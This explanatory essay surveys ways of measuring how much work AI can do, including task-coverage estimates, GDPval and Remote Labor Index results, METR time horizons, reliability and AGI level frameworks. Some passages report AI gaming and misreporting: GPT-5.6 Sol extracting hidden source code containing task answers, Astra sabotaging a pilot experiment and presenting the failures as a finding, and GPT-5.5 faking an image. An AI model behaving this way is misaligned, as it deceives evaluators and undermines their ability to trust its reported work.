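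Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) estimates the share of a job that AI does. It counts a task fully if Claude automates it and half if Claude assists a person, then weights each task by the time workers spend on it. If a clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that Claude automates and 20% on tasks where it assists, the covered share is 50%. Anthropic compares its figures with a theoretical measure from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. Anthropic reports that 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics jobs are within AI's reach by that measure. Someone still has to do the rest of a task when AI halves the time it takes, so the 94% isn't a share that AI could do alone.

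Another of Anthropic's measures, "effective coverage", also accounts for how often Claude succeeds. For data entry keyers, this figure is higher than the share of their tasks for which people use Claude. Failures can only lower effective coverage, so the few tasks that Claude handles must take up a large part of a keyer's day. This is the opposite of the job in which eight tasks out of ten took only 30% of the hours. Claude estimates the success rates from transcripts, as The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains. These estimates are uncertain because a transcript often ends before anyone has used the result.

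In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than the measured use in their occupation suggests. They may have overestimated that share, or they may use other companies' models, and Anthropic can't see that usage.

### Why the shares differ so much

Brand and Burnham compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In February 2026, the best scores on the three benchmarks ranged from 4% to 74%.

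| Benchmark | Typical work | Average time for a professional | Who judges | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research and writing in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Human experts, against a professional's work | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Analysis for banks, consultancies and law firms | 2 hours | An AI model, using a list of required facts | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | Human evaluators, against a freelancer's work | 4% |

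Task length doesn't explain well why models do better on some benchmarks than others. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety found that, within the Remote Labor Index, models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken a professional many hours as on short ones.

The type of work explains more. Most GDPval tasks produce a document or a spreadsheet, while most freelance projects in the index produce visual or audio work, and the models of early 2026 were much better with text than with images and sound. GDPval also makes the task easier by supplying exactly the files a worker needs. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to find the relevant files among duplicates and other clients' documents, as a worker might in a real office.

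The standard for passing can affect the share even more. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch would have rejected every one of their submissions or sent it back for revision, so the share of tasks they finished to its standard was zero.

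The result also depends on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its scores for older models matched those of human evaluators. But the AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was malformed. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and AI was still weak at using such software.

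### The jagged frontier

Even with the same judges and weights, the shares would differ, because AI's abilities are uneven. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues had 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants work either with GPT-4 or without AI. On 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

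The researchers also designed one task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. It was a business case in which the spreadsheet figures suggested one answer, but interview notes showed that answer was wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI got the case right, compared with only 60 to 70% of those with AI. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so these numbers don't describe current models. The experiment is still useful because the two kinds of task looked about equally hard to the consultants, and these skilled professionals trusted the AI on the kind it was bad at.

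Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, returned to the idea in a 2025 essay on "jagged AGI". He was impressed that OpenAI's o3 model could plan and carry out a small marketing project from a single request. But it failed a famous riddle that had been altered to make the answer obvious, apparently because it recognised the riddle and gave the original answer. In Mollick's sense, a system can be AGI in some areas while people still have to find out where it fails. Morris and colleagues took up jagged capabilities again in 2026.

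The unevenness may have shrunk since then. Anthropic's release page for Fable 5.2 gives percentage scores for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on 11 tests. The gap between the best and worst scores was about 66 points for Fable 5.1, from 83.5% at operating a computer to 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, and 48 points for Fable 5.2. Scores rose by an average of 25 points on the five tests where Fable 5.1 was weakest, compared with 11 points on the other six. Simulated robotics improved most, from 27.6% to 64.9%.

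This is good evidence that AI's weak areas are improving fast. It's much weaker evidence that AI has become less jagged, because no score can exceed 100%, so benchmarks may miss further improvement in its strongest areas. For example, Astra has almost no room left to improve on FrontierMath, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has also helped to solve long-standing open problems, and no FrontierMath score can reflect that.

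Equal scores on two benchmarks also wouldn't mean equal ability, because the benchmarks can differ in how hard they are for people. With tools, Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Hardly any human could do that, but human professionals have completed every project in the Remote Labor Index, where the model scores 41%. Relative to people, the model's performance on the two benchmarks therefore differs by more than its scores do. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety still found tasks that a skilled professional can do quickly and AI can't do, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

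AI models also differ in which tasks they can do. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. "The share of tasks AI can do" could therefore refer to one model or to all of them together. If one model can do 40% of the tasks on a list and another can do 20%, the two together can do between 40% and 60%, depending on how many tasks both can do.

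### Are the tasks too easy to grade?

A common complaint about benchmarks is that researchers choose tasks that are easy to specify and grade, which tend to be the ones AI does best. GDPval is open to this complaint because it leaves out work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its prompts also include the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less.

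Epoch's tests of models on its own work support the same conclusion. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, one model, Astra, limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone grading with a checklist might well have given Astra credit for running the experiment and writing up a result.

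Researchers can avoid part of the problem. Mazeika and colleagues started from work that people had sold, and they dropped detailed checklists after finding that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Choosing tasks for ease of grading can make AI look worse as well as better. The Remote Labor Index excludes back-end programming because evaluators can't easily inspect it in a web viewer, even though programming is one of AI's strongest areas. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so its list contained only tasks that AI hadn't yet mastered.

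Epoch's October score of zero doesn't clearly conflict with the scores of around 20% that the same models got on freelance projects. A model with a 20% chance of passing each of 11 unrelated tasks would fail all of them about 9% of the time. The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), is harder to attribute to chance. It again found that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee, although one of them could now complete 41% of the freelance projects. Benchmark shares probably overstate how much open-ended office work AI can finish alone, but nobody has measured well by how much.

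### Are jobs more than lists of tasks?

Brand and Burnham think even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. In all three, the AI receives one self-contained request and returns one result. An employee also has to work out what needs doing, ask questions and keep the company's policies in mind. Brand and Burnham expect that as AI carries out more tasks, people will spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

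*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees began to build tools to monitor the agents. This "meta-work" adds to the total number of tasks from which AI's share is calculated. If AI does eight of a job's ten tasks and the worker then takes on three new supervisory ones, AI's share by count drops from 80% to 62%, although it can do as much as before.

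Other companies have changed people's jobs in similar ways. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. A list of tasks drawn up before such a change soon stops matching the jobs people do.

One reply is that planning and supervision are tasks too, so researchers can add them to the list and test AI on them. The agent that criticises other agents' work on freelance projects already does a little supervision. The reply works for any duty someone can describe, but the list will always leave out some of the job's duties, and the ones people forget to write down may be the hardest for AI.

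Mazeika and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have general abilities like those of humans, and could learn new jobs as they appeared. A changing list of tasks would then be no obstacle. An electronic calculator, by contrast, could replace people who did calculations for a living but couldn't do their next jobs, because it had no other skills. However, the argument depends on AI being able to do nearly everything, and a perfect score on their index wouldn't establish that, because the index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work with clients or a team.

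## How often AI succeeds, and on tasks of what length

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An employer would also want to know whether the model fails mainly on long projects, and whether it would succeed again on a job it has already done once. Richard Ngo proposed a scale based on task length in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), because he thought a yes-or-no threshold was becoming less useful as AGI got closer. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the system, are limited to time t for each task.

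| t | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer a trivia question, recognise an object, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, blur an image in Photoshop, look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, write a short article, diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop a new app, review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Found a startup, write an operating system, make a scientific discovery |
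| 1 year | Basically everything |

The scale also extends to groups of people. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t, and Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. He judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs.

Ngo chose time as the measure because staying coherent over a long task is hard, even for humans. Training a model on long tasks also takes more computing power and yields fewer examples. One commenter, who had helped to design a new type of lidar (a laser rangefinder), replied that the kind of task matters more than its length. Summarising a 10,000-page book and working out how an unfamiliar device behaves might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected AI to be able to summarise the book soon and thought large language models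 might never be able to work out the device. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise guess.

Ngo also thought it more likely than not that, by the end of 2025, AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. Todd remarked that the models of early 2026 often failed at simple web navigation, which suggests that this didn't happen. Yet by then AI could do many programming tasks that take people hours, so a task's length is a useful but rough guide to how hard it is for AI.

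### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody has tested AI on a fair sample of all cognitive tasks at each length, so no one can say with confidence what value of t a system has reached. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures something narrower called a "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person.

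METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes people. METR hires professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate. The roughly 230 tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

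The model then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, with a harness that gives it tools. Software scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review any runs that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and it can be written as:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, falling from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses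 80%.

METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdko reported when the results came out in August 2025. These figures give a β of about 0.8. GPT-5 would then succeed roughly 36% of the time on a task of about four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone, though people often read it that way. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Joining short tasks together doesn't make a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR has in mind work like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

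### From seconds to hours

The later version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists earlier horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024.

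By the end of 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, uses this figure as its example. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours 59 minutes in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative. But she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could test its limits.

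In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depended heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how it scored them.

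METR published a larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

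Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) probably gives the wrong time horizon for GPT-6 Astra. The article, published on a Chinese business site the week after the launch, reports 12 hours of independent work at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. METR's log of time-horizon measurements runs to May and has no entry for Astra, which came out in September. Both figures closely match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, so the article may have used an older model's horizon. It also mistakenly treats the horizon as time the model spends working alone.

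*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what Astra can do without first writing out its reasoning, and puts its 50% time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This can't be compared with METR's figures, because METR lets models reason and use tools within a generous budget.

### If the risk of failure were constant

Longer tasks may be harder just because they offer more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete an eight-step task about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To complete the task 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right 98.7% of the time.

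The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that AI agents might behave this way, with a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task (as measured by human working time). Success would then decay like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon h would be its half-life:

success rate = (½)^(t ÷ h)

The success rate is 50% at h, 25% at twice h and 12.5% at three times h. Setting the formula equal to 80% gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

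The table compares this prediction with METR's results. For Opus 4.6, METR's March note implies an 80% horizon of just over an hour. For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon of 16 hours comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The 80% horizon of 4 hours is Ramez Naam's reading of METR's chart, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | METR's 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
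|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | Just over 1 h | About 0.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | About 5 h 10 min | About 4 h | About 0.25 |

All three ratios are below 0.32, so the models fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from their results on long ones.

Differences between tasks could produce this pattern even if the failure rate were constant within each task. Suppose the AI is bad at half of all tasks, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and good at the other half, with a half-life of 8 hours. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The AI would fail some short tasks because they are of the kind it is bad at, but still complete many long tasks of the kind it is good at. We would therefore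 expect a low ratio from a jagged system whose weak spots don't all lie in long tasks.

Some of the gap comes from METR's fitted curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few stray failures there can make its slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. This raises the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about 0.1 to somewhat above 0.2, still below 0.32.

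OpenAI's figures on its own work allow another check, independent of METR's tasks and curve. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so success on the longer tasks would have been about 21%. In March, the two figures were 23% and 13%, and a constant failure rate would have put the second at about 5%. Both times, success fell much less with length than a constant failure rate would imply.

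The type of task mattered more than doubling its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for three broader categories from the same data: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may differ between these categories, which could explain some of the spread. Assuming a constant failure rate still helps show why long chains of steps are risky, but it doesn't reliably predict how an agent will do on a particular job.

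### Would it succeed again?

A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails the rest. METR's results for GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

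This makes a large difference to anyone who plans to run an agent more than once. If every task were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a coin toss only on the middle third of tasks, three attempts would produce at least one success about 62.5% of the time, and more attempts could never raise that above 67%. The same pattern helps someone who needs the agent to succeed every time, because it would succeed three times in a row on 37.5% of tasks rather than 12.5%.

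For the same reason, an agent's average success rate doesn't determine its chance of doing one task correctly eight times in a row. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its chance of eight successes in a row is 43%. If it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, its chance of eight in a row on a randomly chosen task is 90%. Both agents have the same average score, but the second would be much easier to work with, because users could learn which task to do themselves.

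Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested more than a dozen models on two benchmarks and assessed separately whether an agent behaved the same way when it repeated a task, whether it coped with changes such as reworded instructions, whether its failures were predictable, and how bad they were. They found that recent gains in average ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study came out in February, so it included none of the models that led in December.

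A system that is sensitive to wording is less reliable in practice than on a benchmark, because a benchmark usually gives the same instructions on every run, while customers describe the same problem in many different ways. METR believes that the prompts in a test harness can also change how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol might have cheated more or less often with a different prompt.

METR's own data are more encouraging about whether reliability keeps up. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. When it compared several ways of fitting the curve, the one that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single slope for every model. With a single slope, the ratio between the two horizons is fixed, so when one doubles, the other does too.

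These findings don't have to conflict. METR's 80% horizon pools many tasks, so it can rise because the agent now always succeeds on tasks it used to fail, even if its results on the uncertain ones remain as erratic as before. Rabanser and colleagues measured that erratic behaviour directly. But there are also signs of a lag in real work. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, even though the company's agents got much better at tasks of two hours or more that year.

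### How reliable is reliable enough?

Marcus thinks a 50% success rate is a low bar that doesn't measure reliability, which he sees as generative AI's main weakness. He also points out that Mythos Preview seemed to exhaust METR's tasks only because the standard was 50%, and that there was still plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%.

Whether 50% is too low depends on what people do with the result. Suppose someone gives a task to an AI, checks the work, and does the whole task again by hand if it is wrong. This saves time on average if

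success rate > (time to instruct + time to check) ÷ time to do it yourself.

Delegating a four-hour task that takes 10 minutes to explain and 30 minutes to check saves time on average if the agent's success rate is above 17%. At OpenAI's 46%, a researcher with a three-hour task saves time as long as instructing and checking take less than about 83 minutes in total. An unreliable agent can therefore be well worth using if its mistakes are easy to spot, as they often are when code has to pass a test.

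Checking isn't always quick, though. TechRadar reports that the agents at OpenAI need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A checker will also miss some errors. If an agent is right 90% of the time and the checker catches 80% of its failures, about 2% of the accepted work will still be wrong.

When nobody checks an AI's work, how reliable it must be depends on how much harm an error does. If the AI saves a bookkeeper three minutes on each entry, but each undetected mistake takes five hours to fix, it must be right more than 99% of the time to save any time overall. The required rate is higher for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

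The bookkeeper can't tell from METR's charts whether an AI is good enough. GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes if its failure rate were constant and about 30 seconds on METR's fitted curve. METR has too little data to tell which is closer, and gives this as its reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If a bug made 2% of the tasks impossible, for instance, even a perfect agent would score 98%. METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the others. That's a reasonable guess because the other two trends agree, but they only go up to an 80% success rate.

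### Software, clean grading and too few long tasks

The best-known weakness of the time horizon as a measure of general intelligence is that it is based almost entirely on software tasks. In July 2025, METR responded by estimating horizons on other kinds of benchmark, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found that horizons grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. These results support METR's claim about the trend but make any single horizon less informative. An AI with a 12-hour horizon in programming may have a horizon of minutes in another job, so its programming horizon alone doesn't make it a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense.

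Even within machine learning, the measured time horizon depends on the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied a method similar to METR's to another benchmark and got about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about six times METR's. The time horizon doubled every 4.8 months, in line with METR's recent trend.

Some work may have no time horizon. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall with task length, so the curve is flat and doesn't cross 50% or 80% at any length. For example, a model that can't judge whether a picture looks right is as likely to get a small design job wrong as a big one.

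Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too contrived for us to learn much from them, even about programming. As he acknowledges, METR's paper lists many of the problems. Software must be able to score every answer, which rules out most tasks that need judgement. The agent never has to work with or against anyone else, it rarely has to ration a limited resource, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

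METR's November update was meant to cover some of what was missing. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI companies can train a model by trial and error on problems where a computer can check the answer, such as maths and code, but this is much harder when nobody can quickly judge an answer. Nearly all of METR's older tasks have answers that are easy to check, so results on them probably overstate how fast AI is improving at work in general.

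There were also few long tasks. None of the roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. A few tasks could change the result substantially. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning tasks. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to a quarter. Lee reports that David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

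The growth trend is less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than the individual time horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves but the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if the errors differ between short and long tasks. For example, METR might have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

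The people METR times are also new to the task. Someone who has worked on the same software for years might finish much faster, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. This matters for Naam's strongest criticism, that AI does far worse in real jobs than on METR's tasks. He estimates from company data that the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 41 times as long as his Google estimate and 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate.

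Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. That would explain most of the gap, and messier work, harder grading and errors in the extrapolation would account for the remaining factor of three or four. But a manager who wants to know how much an experienced employee can hand over to AI needs the figure from real work, which by Naam's estimate was still only minutes in late 2026.

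## Which people AI is compared with

If an experienced employee is ten times faster than the people METR times, an AI that completes "ten-hour" tasks is doing work that takes the employee one hour. Any claim that a system outperforms some share of people likewise depends on who is in the comparison group.

Suppose 2% of adults can program. A system as good as the median programmer would then outperform about 99% of adults at programming. But a system that outperforms 90% of adults might still be worse than every programmer, because nearly all of those adults can't program at all. In this case, "better than 90% of people" is a much lower standard than "better than half of programmers", even though it sounds more impressive.

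### The Levels of AGI

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the Levels of AGI, a scale for grading AI systems by how well they perform compared with people and whether their abilities are narrow or general. The researchers have since renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional". Their examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
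|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
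| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, the group includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI must match the median of such a group on most cognitive tasks, so it is compared with programmers at programming and with lawyers at law. No single person could meet that standard, so a Competent AGI would be closer to a workforce of average practitioners than to an average person.

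Level 1 compares a system with unskilled people and Level 2 compares it with skilled people, which leaves a gap between the levels. A system that outperforms 40% of programmers is far better than an unskilled person, but it isn't Competent. Morris and colleagues also apply their own rule loosely. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert partly because it produces better pictures than most people can draw, but they should have compared it with people who are skilled at drawing.

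*Levels of AGI* rated the chatbots of 2023 as Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, which made them Emerging AGI overall. The paper left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass, though it said the share would probably be very high but below 100%, since people are also inconsistent. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, lead author Meredith Ringel Morris said that finding the right tasks was still "an active area of research". Without an agreed set of tasks, nobody can say for certain which level Astra or Fable 5.2 has reached.

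GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval is a share of comparisons, not of people, so it doesn't put the model at the 74th percentile. Suppose the members of a profession are all equally good, though the quality of each person's work varies from day to day. An AI that is slightly better on average would outperform 100% of the profession but might win only 55% of comparisons. To give an AI a percentile, researchers have to test each person on enough tasks to rank the people too.

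The levels show how far apart existing definitions are. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI fits many of them best, including Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. They place the definition in OpenAI's Charter two levels higher, at Exceptional AGI. That is a demanding reading of the Charter's phrase "outperform humans", which could also mean doing better than the median worker.

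Autonomy has a separate scale of six levels. At the lowest level, people do everything. At the next five, AI is a tool for minor sub-tasks, a consultant that does substantial work when asked, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while people guide it, and an agent that acts on its own. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose how much autonomy to allow. For example, someone with a fully self-driving car might switch off the automation to teach a teenager to drive. Under this scheme, a system that only answered questions could still be Exceptional AGI, but the Charter would exclude it because it isn't "highly autonomous".

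### How general is general?

The Levels of AGI table has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that generality also comes in degrees, and that we need to know how general an agent is to predict its effects. They propose five levels of generality, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task.

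| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thinking | None given |
| G.5 | Every cognitive task that humans can do | None given |

The objection is a fair criticism of the table in the DeepMind paper, but less so of the paper's definition of generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and a range can be wider or narrower. But the table has only two columns, so a system that could do a third of all cognitive tasks would have to count as either narrow or general.

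Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the opposite problem, because their levels don't specify how well an agent must do or which people it must match. They describe both G.1 and G.3 in terms of mastery. But AlphaGo, at G.1, had beaten one of the world's best Go players, while ChatGPT-3.5, at G.3, needed people to check its facts by their own account. G.3 also includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which is much more capable than ChatGPT-3.5.

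The two schemes would be more useful together. Someone could report, for instance, that a system matches the median practitioner on 60% of tasks and the top tenth on 25%. That would describe its breadth and skill without anyone having to decide whether it is "general".

### Ten faculties

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, another DeepMind team that included Morris and Legg, proposed comparing AI with the educated public instead of with skilled practitioners. They list ten faculties of human thinking, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking, such as noticing an error or judging how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks. The other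 two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

To measure a faculty, researchers would give the AI varied tasks that isolate that faculty. They would keep the tasks private, so that the AI couldn't have seen the answers in training, and have an independent group check the tasks and the results. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and work out what percentage of them the AI outperforms. In the resulting profile, a system might outperform 95% of people on memory but only 20% on metacognition.

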